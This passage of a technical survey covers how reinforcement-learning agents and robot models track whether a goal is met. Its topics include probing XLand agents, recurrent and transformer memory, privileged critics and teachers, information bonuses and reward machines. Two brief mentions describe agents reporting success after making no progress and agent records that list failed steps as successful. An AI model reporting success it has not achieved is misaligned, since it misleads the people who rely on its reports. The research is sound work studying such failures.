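A Kohonen network is a map of connected points, each representing a typical pattern of activations. During fitting, which uses no labels, the point closest to a recorded pattern moves towards it and pulls its neighbours along, so similar patterns end up in the same part of the map. The researchers then calculated the fraction of patterns assigned to each point for which a property, such as "the goal is met", was true. They could guess the property from the activations by finding the nearest point and answering "true" if its fraction was above a threshold.

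They scored these guesses by balanced accuracy, the average of accuracy on states where the property is true and accuracy on states where it is false. If a goal is met in 10% of steps, always answering "not met" is right 90% of the time but has a balanced accuracy of 0.5. They counted a property as represented if the score was at least 0.8.

| Property | Result |
|---|---|
| The agent is in a rewarding state | Represented |
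| "Rewarding state and knows it": the predictions for the satisfied option are also all correct | Represented |
| More than one predicate still has to change before the goal is met | Represented |
| The truth of every predicate in the goal, including those in options the agent is not pursuing | Not represented in any of the three modules |

The last result is notable because the predictor's training labels covered all the predicates relevant to the goal. Stooke and colleagues conclude that the agent attends mainly to the option it is following. An agent carrying a pyramid to the orange floor might then not notice that a rolling sphere had satisfied another option. But a score below 0.8 does not prove the information is absent. The map preserves broad patterns, and a probe trained specifically on the missing predicates might find them.

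A score of 0.8 also allows many errors. Suppose the goal is met in 10% of steps, and the guesses are right 80% of the time both when it is met and when it is not. Only 31% of the "met" guesses would be correct. The lamp agent, which needs a belief of at least 2/3 to declare success, should not do so on that evidence alone. The agent may judge more accurately than these guesses, because the map discards much of the detail in its activations.

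Combining many tasks can also make a probe look better than it is. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two programming tasks. An agent solved one in nine of ten attempts and the other in one of ten. A predictor that uses only these failure rates scores 0.9 on AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random failure above a random success, with ties counting half. Among attempts at the same task, it scores 0.5, no better than chance. Some of the XLand score could likewise come from recognising goals that are usually met. Comparing states where the goal is met with states where it is not, within the same task, would remove this advantage.

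### The agent with three cubes

In one episode that Stooke and colleagues describe, the agent is in a large open room with a black, a purple and a yellow cube. The black and yellow cubes must each be near the purple one, but not near each other. One solution is to line up the cubes with the purple one in the middle.

The agent first brings the cubes together. After about 10 seconds, it inspects them when the black and yellow cubes are too close together, then starts moving them again. It repeats this for several dozen seconds. At around 50 seconds, it reaches a correct arrangement by chance, inspects it and stops moving the cubes, so it keeps collecting reward that it cannot see.

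An agent that recognised success from its images would be expected to behave this way. But Stooke and colleagues note that when the agent stopped, its activations and its estimate of future reward still did not look like those of a "content" agent. It may have relied on some other signal or stopped for an unrelated reason. An agent that shuffled cubes for a random length of time would also sometimes stop at the right moment. A stronger test would be to compare how often the agent stops after correct and incorrect arrangements, or to move a cube while the agent is looking away and check whether it starts work again when it looks back.

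### Tracking hidden states without labels

Networks can learn to track unseen parts of the state without the labels that the XLand agents had. In *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022) trained five kinds of recurrent network on small POMDPs. The networks received observations and their previous actions, and learned from reward. The researchers knew the probabilities in each POMDP, so they could compute or approximate the correct belief. They then measured the mutual information between that belief and the network's hidden state, which is how much one reveals about the other, in bits.

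One of the problems is a T-shaped maze with a corridor of length 50. The first observation shows whether the treasure lies up or down at the far end, and the agent has to remember it. A hidden state that always identified which of the 102 possible states was correct would carry about 6.67 bits. The best networks reached about 6.5, and no network with less than 5 bits collected the maximum reward. The correlation between mutual information and total reward was 0.82 in this maze, and between 0.53 and 0.60 in the four other main test problems.

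Lambrechts and colleagues then added variables that did not affect the reward. As training progressed, the hidden states carried less information about these variables and more about the relevant ones. This suggests that a network will track goal status if doing so helps it earn reward. In the maze, the episode ends as soon as the agent turns at the junction, so recognising the treasure would not help. In XLand, episodes continue after success and the agent's next move can preserve or undo it, so recognising success can help.

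The correlation does not show that a better belief caused the higher reward. The hidden states also carried less information about the belief when the researchers made the agent act more randomly, so an agent's internal estimate may be least reliable in situations its policy rarely produces.

### Progress and completion in robot models

Researchers have recently used probes to study vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Many of these models learn by copying demonstrations, so they may have no reward even in training.

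*Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States* (2025) examines one such model, OpenVLA. In one task the robot has to put a bowl on a plate, and a program labels each frame by whether the bowl is on the plate, meaning the goal is met. Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, cite this work as evidence that probes can read such relations from OpenVLA's activations. However, the probe was trained only on successful episodes, five per task, so it could do well by recognising the last stage of a familiar movement without detecting whether the bowl had landed on the plate.

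Bhardwaj and colleagues probed another robot model, π0.5, for task progress, which they defined as the fraction of a demonstration's time remaining. A linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of activations, predicted this fraction with an R² of 0.95, where 1 is perfect. They then changed the object named in the instruction, for example from a pear to an apple, but kept the images the same. The probe's output hardly changed, so it could not have been measuring progress on the instruction. In a separate test, the robot likewise reached for the original fruit in all ten episodes after the instruction named a different one.

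Retraining the probe with swapped instructions, labelled as no progress, made it respond to the wording, but R² fell to 0.33. Bhardwaj and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of progress mixes elapsed time with real completion. By this measure, a robot that makes the right movements but drops a pear beside a plate may look finished.

A follow-up, *Progress Probes P²* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026), used the signal to detect failures. Its monitor flags a run when the decoded progress falls too far behind the average successful demonstration. In simulation, it separated failed from successful runs with an AUROC of 0.909. On a real robot arm, it distinguished failed from successful moments with an average AUROC of 0.78, but scored 0.26, worse than chance, when the robot had to pour coffee beans without spilling any. Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest that such failures occupy too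 little of the image to change the activations much.

Elapsed time may also explain some of the monitor's success. The expected time remaining keeps falling during a run, so the monitor will eventually flag a long run even if the activations never change. If failed runs continue until the time limit, their length alone would help identify them.

### Correct code and difficult tasks

In *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026) tested for something closer to goal status. They collected 22,714 runs in which language models edited real software, and ran the relevant tests on each new version of the code. Probes of the models' hidden states predicted whether the current version passed with an AUROC of up to 0.83, compared with 0.5 for probes trained on shuffled labels.

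No task appeared in both the training and test data, so the probes could not have memorised the answers for particular tasks. They could still have learned which kinds of task are difficult. The agents also run tests as they work, so the hidden states may partly reflect test results that the model has just read. This is a legitimate way for an agent to learn whether it has met its goal, but it requires less inference than judging the code itself.

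Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues used runs from the same collection to test whether hidden states in the first ten turns could predict the final outcome. When they compared only runs of the same task, the average AUROC was 0.509 for one model and 0.513 for the other. The 0.83 reported by Silva and colleagues therefore needs the same check within individual tasks, but this finding does not overturn it, because predicting how a run will end is a different problem from judging the current code.

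### Does the agent use the information?

A successful probe shows that an outside observer can extract information from the activations, but the agent may not use that information. Behaviour can be ambiguous too. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026) points out that when a model reports success after making no progress, it may have misjudged the state, or the report may be its default way to end a task.

Researchers can test whether an agent uses the information a probe finds in its activations by changing those activations and observing what the agent does. Bhardwaj and colleagues changed the activations in the first layer of π0.5 so that their probe would indicate 20% more progress. The probe readings in later layers did not change, and the robot's actions did not shift to resemble those from later in the task. They tried only one direction of change, at one layer and one strength, so another intervention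 might have an effect.

*Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)* (2026) reports a more positive result from shifting a robot model's activations towards those seen in successful runs. When steered runs succeeded, the activations stayed close to the successful pattern, while in failed runs they shifted only partly or drifted back. But activations associated with success may reflect a secure grip or a good approach rather than a judgement that the task is finished.

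In XLand, the predicate predictions feed directly into the goal attention module, so they could affect the agent's actions. Replacing this architecture with a simpler one reduced performance by about 30%, but the replacement changed several things at once, so it does not show how much the predictions contributed. A more direct test would change a single prediction from "near" to "not near" and see whether the agent went back to moving the cubes.

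Some agents' final outputs make little use of evidence in their hidden states. *Claim Laundering* (2026) examines how models judge whether an agent's last step took effect, including when the written record lists a failed step as successful. Among steps recorded as successful on a simulated shopping site, the open models' own scores separated real successes from failures with an AUROC of only 0.53 to 0.65, while probes of the same models' hidden states reached 1.00.

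## How do agents learn to remember and to check?

An agent that has turned away from the ball and the box can work out whether they are next to each other by remembering what it saw or by turning round to look again. It has to learn both skills. In a simulator, developers can use the true state as privileged information to teach these skills faster, although some ways of using it teach the agent never to look.

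### What different memories keep

The simplest memory is frame stacking, in which the network receives the last few images together. Tao and colleagues note that researchers usually treat four stacked frames of an Atari game as the full state. Four frames can show how fast something is moving, but not where the agent dropped a ball fifty steps ago.

A recurrent network has to fit everything it remembers into a hidden state of fixed size. The best-known version is the LSTM (long short-term memory). Each of its memory cells follows the rule

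cₜ = fₜ cₜ₋₁ + iₜ uₜ

where cₜ₋₁ is the stored value and uₜ is new content. The forget gate fₜ and the input gate iₜ are numbers between 0 and 1 that the network computes at each step. If the forget gate stays at 0.99, about 37% of a stored value remains after 100 steps. At 0.9, less than 0.003% remains.

Developers usually train recurrent networks on limited stretches of experience. If the agent drops the ball in one stretch and needs its position only in a later one, the training signal does not reach back to the moment when the network should have stored the position.

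A transformer receives a long window of past inputs and learns which to use for each decision. Some robot models also store encoded images in a memory bank outside the network and retrieve a few at each step.

| Memory | What remains of the ball and box | When the agent loses it |
|---|---|---|
| Frame stacking | The last images that showed them | After a fixed, small number of steps |
| Recurrent network | Whatever the network learned to store | When the value fades or new content replaces it |
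| Transformer | The old inputs, as long as they are in the window | When they leave the window |
| Memory bank | Encoded images from the whole episode | When retrieval picks the wrong images |

A better score with memory does not prove that the agent remembers anything useful. In some simulated walking tasks, Tao and colleagues found that recurrent networks given part of the state outscored memoryless networks given all of it, so missing information cannot explain the difference. For their test suite, they chose tasks in which the same kind of agent does better when it receives more of the state. On these tasks, recurrent and transformer agents beat memoryless ones but scored below the agents with more information. They left out one maze because it was too hard for all three memory-based algorithms they tested.

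### Replacing an outdated memory

A memory can go out of date, as when somebody reopens a door that the agent remembers as closed. *Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning* (Shchendrigin, Cherepanov and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can replace old information. In its Endless T-Maze, the agent walks through a series of corridors. A signal at the start of each corridor shows which way to turn at the end, and all earlier signals become useless.

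With ten corridors of random length, up to ten cells each, the LSTM agent succeeded in every test episode. A transformer succeeded in 1% of episodes, and two newer designs with structured memories never succeeded. One of the newer designs, which lets old information decay at set rates, did well when all the corridors had the same length. Recurrent networks without gates also did worse than the LSTM. Shchendrigin and colleagues suggest that the LSTM's advantage comes from its learned forget gate, which can discard a signal when a new one arrives rather than after a fixed time.

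The transformer did no better than guessing even with a single corridor, so its result is weak evidence about replacing memories. Shchendrigin and colleagues attribute this performance to the transformer's instability when rewards are rare. In a grid world with one coloured cube and more frequent rewards, the transformer succeeded every time and the LSTM 52% of the time.

The harder versions of that grid world come closer to tracking a goal among moving objects. Three cubes stand on a 5 by 5 grid, and the agent must visit three targets in turn while the other cubes sometimes jump to new cells. The agent sees the cubes' colours only at certain moments, so it has to update its memory of which cube is where. Every agent scored zero, so it is unclear from the scores whether the memories were at fault or the agents never learned the task.

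### Memory in robot manipulation

*Memory, Benchmark & Robots* (2025) introduced 32 memory tasks for simulated robot arms. In one of them, the agent sees a coloured cube for five steps, waits five more steps with the cube gone, and must then pick the same colour from three, five or nine cubes. With frequent rewards, an LSTM beat a memoryless network at three colours, but both scored almost zero at five and nine.

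The robot model OpenVLA picked the correct colour out of three 59% of the time when it planned eight movements at once, but only 21% when it planned four. A longer plan lets the robot choose its movements from an early view, which can replace memory over short gaps. *MemoryVLA* (2025) later reported an average improvement of 11.8% over earlier models on five of these tasks, with the largest gain, 41%, in a shell game where mugs hide a ball.

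Three benchmarks from 2026 test more kinds of memory:

- RoboMME, from Dai, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *RoboMME*, has 16 tasks that involve counting, hidden objects, references to earlier events and copying a demonstration.
- RMBench, from Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RMBench*, has nine tasks for two-armed robots. Chen and colleagues grade them by the smallest number of past observations that an optimal policy must keep.
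- HIDE, from Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Enhancing Skill-Level Memory for Partially Observable Robotic Manipulation*, has 15 tasks in which similar images call for different actions, depending on what happened earlier.

The table gives the average success of the best model of each type. The real-robot tests used only three or four tasks each.

| Benchmark | Simulation, no explicit memory | Simulation, with memory | Real robot, no explicit memory | Real robot, with memory |
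|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboMME | 17.9% | 44.5% | 10% | 62.5% |
| RMBench | 10.4% | 42.0% | 5.8% | 22.5% |
| HIDE | 42.9% | 62.9% | 13% | 89% |

These models differ in their training labels as well as their memory. The best models on RMBench and HIDE learned from labels that marked where each stage of a task ended, and most of their rivals did not.

In RoboMME, Dai and colleagues compared 14 ways of adding memory to the robot model π0.5. The best method gave the model image features from evenly spaced past frames. Written notes about the steps so far worked well for some counting tasks, but hardly at all when the robot had to press a button at the exact moment a moving cube reached its target for, say, the third time. On that task, the image memory succeeded in 42% of episodes, while the best written memory that did not use information from the simulator succeeded in 3%. Recurrent memories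 did worst overall, perhaps because adding a few recurrent layers to an already trained model makes training unstable.

Hidden objects are much harder to remember when they move. MemER, a model that stores selected past images, found a cube under the correct cover in 81% of episodes after watching a video of the cubes being covered. When the covers then swapped places, its success rate fell to 38%.

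People scored 90.5% on RoboMME, but they only chose the next step from a list while a program moved the arm. A version of π0.5 that follows written steps with image coordinates gives a fairer measure of what the robots fail to infer. It succeeded in 84.1% of episodes when the simulator supplied the correct steps and in 32.7% when a language model chose them, so most of the failures with the language model came from the choice of steps rather than the robot's movements.

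RMBench contains the most informative experiment on goal status. Chen and colleagues' model, Mem-0, splits some tasks into steps and uses a small classifier to decide when each step is finished. The classifier checks every frame, and the robot moves to the next step after eight positive results. When the simulator signaled the true end of each step instead, average success on the four tasks that need several memories rose from 28.5% to 45.3%, with no change to the memory itself. In one of these tasks, the robot has to press buttons a given number of times. A press changes the image so little that the classifier misses it, and every model scored zero. With the true signals, Mem-0 reached 14%.

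More memory can also hurt performance. When Chen and colleagues removed the first image of each step from the robot's memory, success at covering and uncovering blocks rose from 68% to 92%. They think the old image biased the robot towards a scene that had since changed. But on the tasks that require one past observation, removing those images cut average success from 52.8% to 26.8%.

Shi and colleagues combine three memories in their model, SEEK. One holds the most recent interactions, one retrieves the older scene that most resembles the current scene, and one counts completed stages. The number of recent interactions held in memory mattered most for tasks such as pressing a button several times. SEEK succeeded in 46% of these tasks with no recent interactions, 44% with two and 62% with six. The counter goes up whenever the model predicts that a stage has ended, so if a prediction is wrong,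 the count stays wrong.

### Training the memory to hold a belief

The previous section described recurrent networks that learned to track hidden states in small mazes from reward alone. Reward is a weaker training signal when the information becomes useful only much later. *Learning Belief Representations for Partially Observable Deep RL* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) includes a task called *Sphinx*, in which one of three boxes contains a reward of 1 and opening any box ends the episode. For a penalty of 0.2, the agent can ask a sphinx, which reveals the right box for a single step. The answer affects the reward only when the agent opens a box several steps later, but it immediately makes the true state easier to predict. Developers can therefore add an auxiliary loss, a second training objective that trains the memory to predict the true state.

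With a suitable loss, such a prediction approaches the agent's belief. Suppose that a network outputs q, its estimate of the probability that the goal is met. The penalty is −ln q if the goal is met and −ln(1 − q) if it is not. Among all the cases with the same history, let p be the fraction in which the goal is met. The average penalty is then

−p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q)

which is smallest when q = p. The network thus learns b(G) without knowing any transition or observation probabilities. It needs the true state only during training.

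Predicting a position is harder. If a ball is equally likely to be in the left or right corner, a network that minimises squared error will predict a point midway between them, where the ball never is. Wang and colleagues' method, Believer, avoids this by training a network to generate several possible hidden states for each history. It first trains another network to pick out the features of the true state that matter for reward but are missing from the current observation. In *Sphinx*, the only such feature is which box is correct. The policy then receives the current observation and the generated samples.

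In one variant, the sphinx gives a random answer half the time. If a random answer is equally likely to name any box, one answer raises the belief in the named box from 1/3 to 2/3, and a second matching answer raises it to 8/9. Believer also learned to perform well in this variant. In a large, hazy room where statues point towards a hidden exit, Believer was the only method that reached the exit consistently.

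In *Leveraging Mutual Information for Asymmetric Learning under Partial Observability*, Nguyen, Dinh and colleagues (2024) later rebuilt Believer with a transformer and different learning algorithms, but it did poorly on all six of their tasks. They also found that its "hidden" features included the agent's own position, which the agent could already see. Their own method directly penalises such overlap, but it also needs careful tuning, and its first stage needs expert demonstrations for robot tasks.

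### A critic that sees the true state

Many agents learn by an actor-critic method. The actor is the policy, and the critic is a second network that estimates how much reward will follow each action. Training uses these estimates to adjust the actor. The critic is needed only during training, so it can have inputs that the actor lacks. An asymmetric actor-critic gives the critic the true state, while the actor gets only its observations and memory. Lambrechts (2025), in *Partial Observability and Asymmetric Observability*, lists three successes of this approach: the control of fusion plasma, champion-level drone racing and a superhuman player of the racing game Gran Turismo.

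A critic that receives only the true state can misjudge the value of checking. In the lamp example, a correct declaration earns 1, a wrong one −2, quitting 0 and a look −0.05. The true state is whether the lamp is on or off, and looking does not change it. Critics usually estimate an action's value by adding its immediate reward to their estimate for the next state. For a state-only critic, a look therefore subtracts 0.05 and leads back to the same state. Looking helps the agent choose better afterwards, but this benefit depends on the agent's history, which the critic does not receive.

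Suppose an agent already uses the camera's readings correctly, but looks in only one episode in ten and otherwise declares at once. At its belief of 0.8, looking is worth 0.59 and declaring at once is worth 0.40. The state-only critic assigns looking a value of only about 0.37, because its estimates for "on" and "off" come mostly from episodes without a look. Training will then discourage looking, although it is the better choice.

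Baisero and Amato showed in 2022 that a critic which receives both the history and the state removes this bias, as Nguyen and colleagues explain. Averaged over the states that the history allows, its values give the correct value for the history:

Q(h, a) = Σₛ b(s) Q(h, s, a)

For an agent that has not yet looked, this critic assigns looking a value of 0.85 if the lamp is on and −0.45 if it is off. Weighted by the agent's belief of 0.8 that the lamp is on, these values average 0.59, as they should. In general, the true state is enough to predict what the environment will do next, but predicting the agent's next action also requires the contents of its memory.

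A critic given only the history would also be unbiased if its memory kept everything that mattered. Lambrechts derives error bounds for critics with and without the state. The two bounds share three terms, but the bound for the critic without the state has a fourth, which measures how far the belief one could form from the agent's memory differs from the belief one could form from its full history. This term is multiplied by 2 ÷ (1 − γ), or 200 when the discount factor γ is 0.99. The state should therefore help most when the memory is poor, as in a recurrent network at the start of training, and this advantage disappears if the memory already holds the full belief. The proof covers linear critics and a memory that does not learn, and a smaller upper bound does not guarantee a smaller error.

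Lanier, Xu and colleagues, in *Learning Interpretable Policies in Hindsight-Observable POMDPs through Partially Supervised Reinforcement Learning*, describe related theory for learners that receive the true states after each training episode. The data that one algorithm needs grows only linearly with the number of actions and logarithmically with the number of candidate models of the environment. However, the algorithm assumes there is a fast way to solve the learned POMDP, which is unrealistic when observations are images.

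### Copying a teacher that sees the true state

Developers can also train a teacher policy that acts on the true state, then train a student to choose the same actions from its observations, a method called teacher-student distillation. Wang and colleagues cite an autonomous driving agent that received only camera images and learned to imitate one that was given the full layout of the road.

Distillation fails when the teacher's choices depend on facts that the student cannot infer from its history, a problem researchers call the imitation gap. Suppose that the goal is met in 60% of the cases in which a certain image appears. The teacher observes the true state, so it stops in exactly those cases. A student that has only the image minimises its copying error by stopping with probability 0.6, for the same reason that the prediction q approached p above. More demonstrations or a larger network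 would not change this, because the student already matches the teacher as closely as it can.

With the lamp's rewards, and a value of 0 for not stopping, the student stops correctly in 36% of cases and wrongly in 24%. Its expected reward is 0.36 − 0.48 = −0.12, so it would do better never to stop. If the image stays the same and the student chooses independently at each step, it has a 94% chance of stopping within three steps, whether or not the goal is met. A student that always takes the most likely action stops at once and is wrong in 40% of cases.

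Looking would reveal the answer at a penalty of 0.05 and raise the expected reward to 0.55. But the teacher never looks, because it already has the answer. Its demonstrations contain no looks, so the student never learns to check.

The gap depends on the student's whole history, not just its current image. *Memory, Benchmark & Robots* trained several models on 1,000 successful runs per task by an agent with privileged information. In the colour task, the student has already seen the cube, so with a good enough memory it could in principle copy that agent perfectly. If the student had to lift a cover to see the cube, copying an agent that already knew the colour would not teach it to lift the cover.

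There are several ways to close or avoid the gap:

- The designer can make the teacher behave as though it lacked the privileged information. HIDE's scripted demonstrations include checking movements, even though the simulator knows where everything is. On a real robot, SEEK learned from demonstrations to search for a hidden object and found it in every test, compared with 64% for an earlier memory model and 32% for π0.5.
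- The teacher can adapt to the student. A 2021 method by Warrington and colleagues, which Lambrechts counts among those with a sound theoretical basis, trains the teacher so that a student who copies it earns as much reward as possible.
- The student can continue to learn from reward after it has copied the teacher. It must then try looking by chance, because copying has made it very unlikely to look.
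- The student can learn to predict the true state and leave the choice of action to a policy trained on those predictions. The policy then learns to act under the uncertainty that it will face in use.

Lanier and colleagues tested the last approach on simple control problems, such as balancing a pole, using short sequences of images. Policies trained on the true state did poorly when given predictions instead, because they were sensitive to small prediction errors. Training the predictor and the policy together worked better, and usually needed less data than training a single network to map images to actions. The basic method, however, assumes that the images reveal the state, so these experiments do not cover agents that must act to gather missing information.

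### Learning to look

Even without a misleading teacher, agents often learn not to seek information. In *Sphinx*, an agent that asks and then opens the right box earns 0.8, while one that guesses earns about 0.33. Early in training, however, the agent does not know how to use the answer. If it asks and then opens a box at random, it earns only 0.13. Asking earns more than guessing only once the agent opens the right box more than 53% of the time after an answer. The agent may stop asking before it gets that accurate, and then it gets no more answers to learn from.

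Wang and colleagues tested this by changing the penalty for asking. With no penalty, every method learned to ask. At a penalty of 0.2, Believer came close to the best possible score, and the actor-critic with both history and state made some progress. At 0.3, only Believer learned to ask, although asking would still have more than doubled any other agent's reward.

One remedy is to add a reward for information during training. Nguyen and colleagues train a network to predict the hidden part of the true state from the agent's history. At each step, the agent receives a bonus based on

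ln P(z | hₜ) − ln P(z | hₜ₋₁)

where z is the true value of the hidden part, and hₜ and hₜ₋₁ are the histories after and before the latest step. In *Sphinx*, an answer raises the probability of the right box from 1/3 to 1, which gives a bonus of ln 3, or about 1.10. If the designer multiplies the bonus by 0.2, it comes to 0.22, which is enough to outweigh the penalty for asking before the agent has learned to use the answer. In practice, Nguyen and colleagues replace the logarithms with a simpler measure of how well the prediction matches z.

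As long as the hidden part does not change, the bonuses in an episode add up to the last log-probability minus the first, so the agent cannot earn more by asking again when it already knows the answer. But too large a bonus will make it gather information that is not worth the effort or is irrelevant to the goal, so the method first selects the hidden features that help predict reward and how the scene will change.

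A designer can also base the reward on the belief itself, for example by rewarding a drop in entropy, a measure of uncertainty. In the lamp example, the belief of 0.8 has an entropy of 0.72 bits. A "bright" reading lowers it to 0.30 bits, and a "dark" one raises it to 0.92. On average, a look lowers the entropy by about 0.28 bits. This reward does not require the true state, so developers can use it outside simulation. However, it also rewards an agent for becoming confident of something false. The bonus used by Nguyen and colleagues compares the prediction with the truth, so it decreases when the agent becomes confident of something false.

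In simulation, the method generally beat all the others tested. The bonus for information was essential in *Sphinx*, where asking carries a penalty. In tasks where information was easy to get or the agent had demonstrations to learn from, training the memory to predict the hidden state was enough.

Most of these tasks test whether an agent can find out where its goal is. The robot tasks come closer to checking for success. A robot arm faces two blocks, or two drawers, that look the same to its depth camera, but only one can move. The robot has to try one, notice whether it moves, remember the result and switch to the other if the first attempt fails. Nguyen and colleagues trained policies in simulation with 80 demonstrations per task, then ran them on a real arm without further training. In half of the 50 tests per task, the robot tried the immovable object first.

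| Task on the real robot | Bonus and memory training | Actor-critic with history and state |
|---|---|---|
| Pull the movable block | 45 of 50 | 34 of 50 |
| Push the movable block | 44 of 50 | 12 of 50 |
| Open the unlocked drawer | 41 of 50 | 32 of 50 |

The robot's remaining failures came mainly from collisions with the blocks and drawers, which triggered its safety stop and ended the test.

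## How can an agent track a goal that has several parts?

Whether a ball is next to a box depends only on where the two are now, but a goal such as "fetch the key, then open the door" also depends on what happened earlier. If the door is open and the key is on its hook, the agent may have used the key and put it back, or somebody else may have opened the door. Even an agent that could see the whole room could not tell from the present scene which had happened. It needs a record of the parts it has completed, and that record will be wrong if the agent misjudges any of them.

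### Reward machines

A reward machine keeps such a record. It is a finite automaton, which has a fixed, usually small number of states and moves between them when named events occur. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments*, define it as a tuple of six parts, (U, u₁, F, AP, δᵤ, δᵣ):

- U is the set of machine states in which the task continues, and u₁ is the state in which it starts.
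- F is the set of terminal states, which end the task.
- AP is a set of propositions, such as "the agent picks up the key", each of which is true or false at every step.
- δᵤ gives the next machine state, and δᵣ the reward, for each machine state and each combination of true propositions.

The key-and-door task needs only two propositions and three machine states. Any event not listed in the table leaves the machine in its current state and gives no reward.

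| Machine state | Event | Next machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key needed | Agent picks up the key | Key fetched | 0 |
| Key fetched | Agent opens the door | Finished | 1 |

A labelling function L connects the machine to the environment. When action a leads from true state s to true state s′, L(s, a, s′) is the set of propositions that are true for that step. If the agent opens an unlocked door before it has the key, the label is "opens the door", and the machine stays in "key needed".

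The reward now depends only on the true state, the action and the machine state, so an agent that knows the true state and the machine state needs no other memory. The goal is still a set of states, as in an ordinary POMDP, but each state is now a pair (s, u) of the true state s and the machine state u, which records the past.

### When the agent cannot see the labels

The labelling function takes true states, so an agent with a narrow view often cannot compute it. In Li and colleagues' *Traffic Light* task, an agent with a forward-facing camera drives along a road to collect a package and bring it home. The agent can reverse through an intersection without seeing the colour of the light. If the light was red, the machine moves to a state that brings a penalty when the agent gets home, and the agent cannot know this until then.

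A machine also preserves mistakes. If a robot drops the key but its camera registers a successful pick-up, the robot's record moves to "key fetched". No later event moves it back, so the robot goes to the door without the key.

Li and colleagues prove that this problem is equivalent to a POMDP whose states are the pairs (s, u). The agent therefore needs a belief about the machine state, given its whole history. Receiving the true labels makes no difference to an agent that sees the full true state, because it could work them out itself, but it can matter a great deal under partial observability. In their counterexample, two hidden states look identical and call for different actions, and a label that is true in only one of them tells the agent which action to take. Labels computed from the true state can thus give the agent extra information about that state, which it loses after training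 if the labels are available only in training.

### Three ways to estimate the machine state

Li and colleagues compare three ways of estimating the machine state from imperfect information. In all three, the true labels determine the reward during training, but the agent never receives them.

The *naive* method guesses the most likely label at each step and moves the machine accordingly. *Independent belief updating* (IBU) keeps a probability b(u) for every machine state. A model estimates the probability P(ℓ) of each possible label ℓ at the current step, and the new belief is

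b′(u′) = Σ b(u) P(ℓ)

where the sum covers every pair of u and ℓ for which δᵤ(u, ℓ) = u′. *Temporal dependency modelling* (TDM) skips the labels and predicts the machine state directly from the history, for example with a recurrent network trained on the true machine states.

Li and colleagues tested the methods in *Traffic Light* and three other simulated tasks. In *Gold Mining*, a robot has to dig up gold and take it to a depot, but it cannot reliably tell gold from worthless pyrite, and it assigns a 0.6 probability of gold to one cell that holds only pyrite. In *Kitchen*, an agent has to make sure three chores are done before it leaves the house, but it can't see which of them need doing until it enters the kitchen. In *Colour Matching*, a robot car has to touch the pillar of the colour named in its instruction and then enter a portal. For every task except *Gold Mining*, they trained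 the estimators on 2,000 episodes of random behaviour, with labels and machine states taken from the simulator.

| Task | Naive | IBU | TDM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold Mining | Digs up pyrite and goes straight to the depot | Digs in the same cells again and again | Digs in several different cells |
| Traffic Light | Reverses through the intersection, even on red | Waits for green | Waits for green |
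| Kitchen | Enters and does the chores | Wanders about outside the kitchen | Enters and does the chores |
| Colour Matching | Learns an effective policy | Learns an effective policy | Learns an effective policy |

In every task, TDM performed about as well as an agent with the true labels. Agents with a memory but no reward machine made little progress in any task.

Some of the other successes came from luck or from the agent's own choices. Each chore has only a 1/3 chance of being done already, so the naive agent guesses that none of them is and enters the kitchen. This guess is often wrong, but it leads to the right behaviour. In *Colour Matching*, only TDM estimated the machine state accurately in random episodes. Li and colleagues believe that the other agents compensated for their poor estimates by driving closer to the pillar, so that they had clearly reached it.

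TDM needs examples labelled with the true machine state for each new task. Some transitions may be too rare for the network to learn, and Li and colleagues warn that TDM could then lead to poor outcomes. The naive method and IBU need only a model that recognises individual events. GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from 2024, recognised events in *Traffic Light* nearly as well as a network trained to do so.

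### Counting the same evidence twice

IBU fails in *Gold Mining* and *Kitchen* because it treats repeated estimates of one fact as separate events. If a cell has a 0.3 chance of holding gold, one dig should raise the agent's belief that it has gold to 0.3. IBU raises that belief to 0.51 after a second dig in the same cell, and to 1 − 0.7ᵏ after k digs, even though digging again doesn't change whether the cell held gold. In *Kitchen*, after ten steps outside the door, IBU gives each chore a 98% chance of being done and all three together a 95% chance. The correct figure for all three is 1/27, or about 4%.

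The lamp example shows a simpler form of the error. The camera reads "bright" for 90% of lit lamps and 20% of unlit ones, so one "bright" reading raises the agent's belief that the lamp is on from 0.8 to 0.947, and three independent ones raise it to 0.997.

But if neither the camera nor the scene moves, the agent may receive the same picture three times. An unlit lamp that looks bright in the first frame then looks bright in all three, so the probability of three "bright" frames from an unlit lamp is 0.2, not 0.2³ = 0.008, and the correct belief is still 0.947.

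This difference can change what the agent should do. If a correct declaration earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one a penalty of 50, the agent should declare success only when its belief is above 50/51, or about 0.980. An agent that counts the frames separately reaches a belief of 0.997 and declares success, with an expected reward of 0.86, but its actual average reward is −1.68.

An agent using a reward machine can declare success after repeated evidence against it. Suppose the machine advances once the lamp has been lit, and a "dark" reading leaves a 1/3 chance that the lamp is on. IBU treats three identical "dark" frames as three separate chances that the lamp was lit, so it calculates a probability of 1 − (2/3)³ = 0.70 that the machine has advanced. In the original version of the example, where a wrong declaration carries a penalty of 2, the agent should declare success when this probability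 is above 2/3. It would therefore declare success even though every frame suggested that the lamp was off.

IBU also can't use new observations to correct its estimate of what happened earlier. Suppose the gripper hides the key, and the robot gives "key fetched" a probability of 0.5. If the robot then sees the key on the floor, that probability should drop to 0. IBU can't lower it because the machine has no transition from "key fetched" back to "key needed". Li and colleagues use a similar case to prove that IBU sometimes gives the wrong belief, no matter how good its label model is.

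On a small map, the agent can avoid double-counting by updating its belief only the first time it digs in each cell. Double-counting is harder to avoid with camera images, because no two frames are exactly alike but many carry the same information. TDM can learn from its training data which observations add new information.

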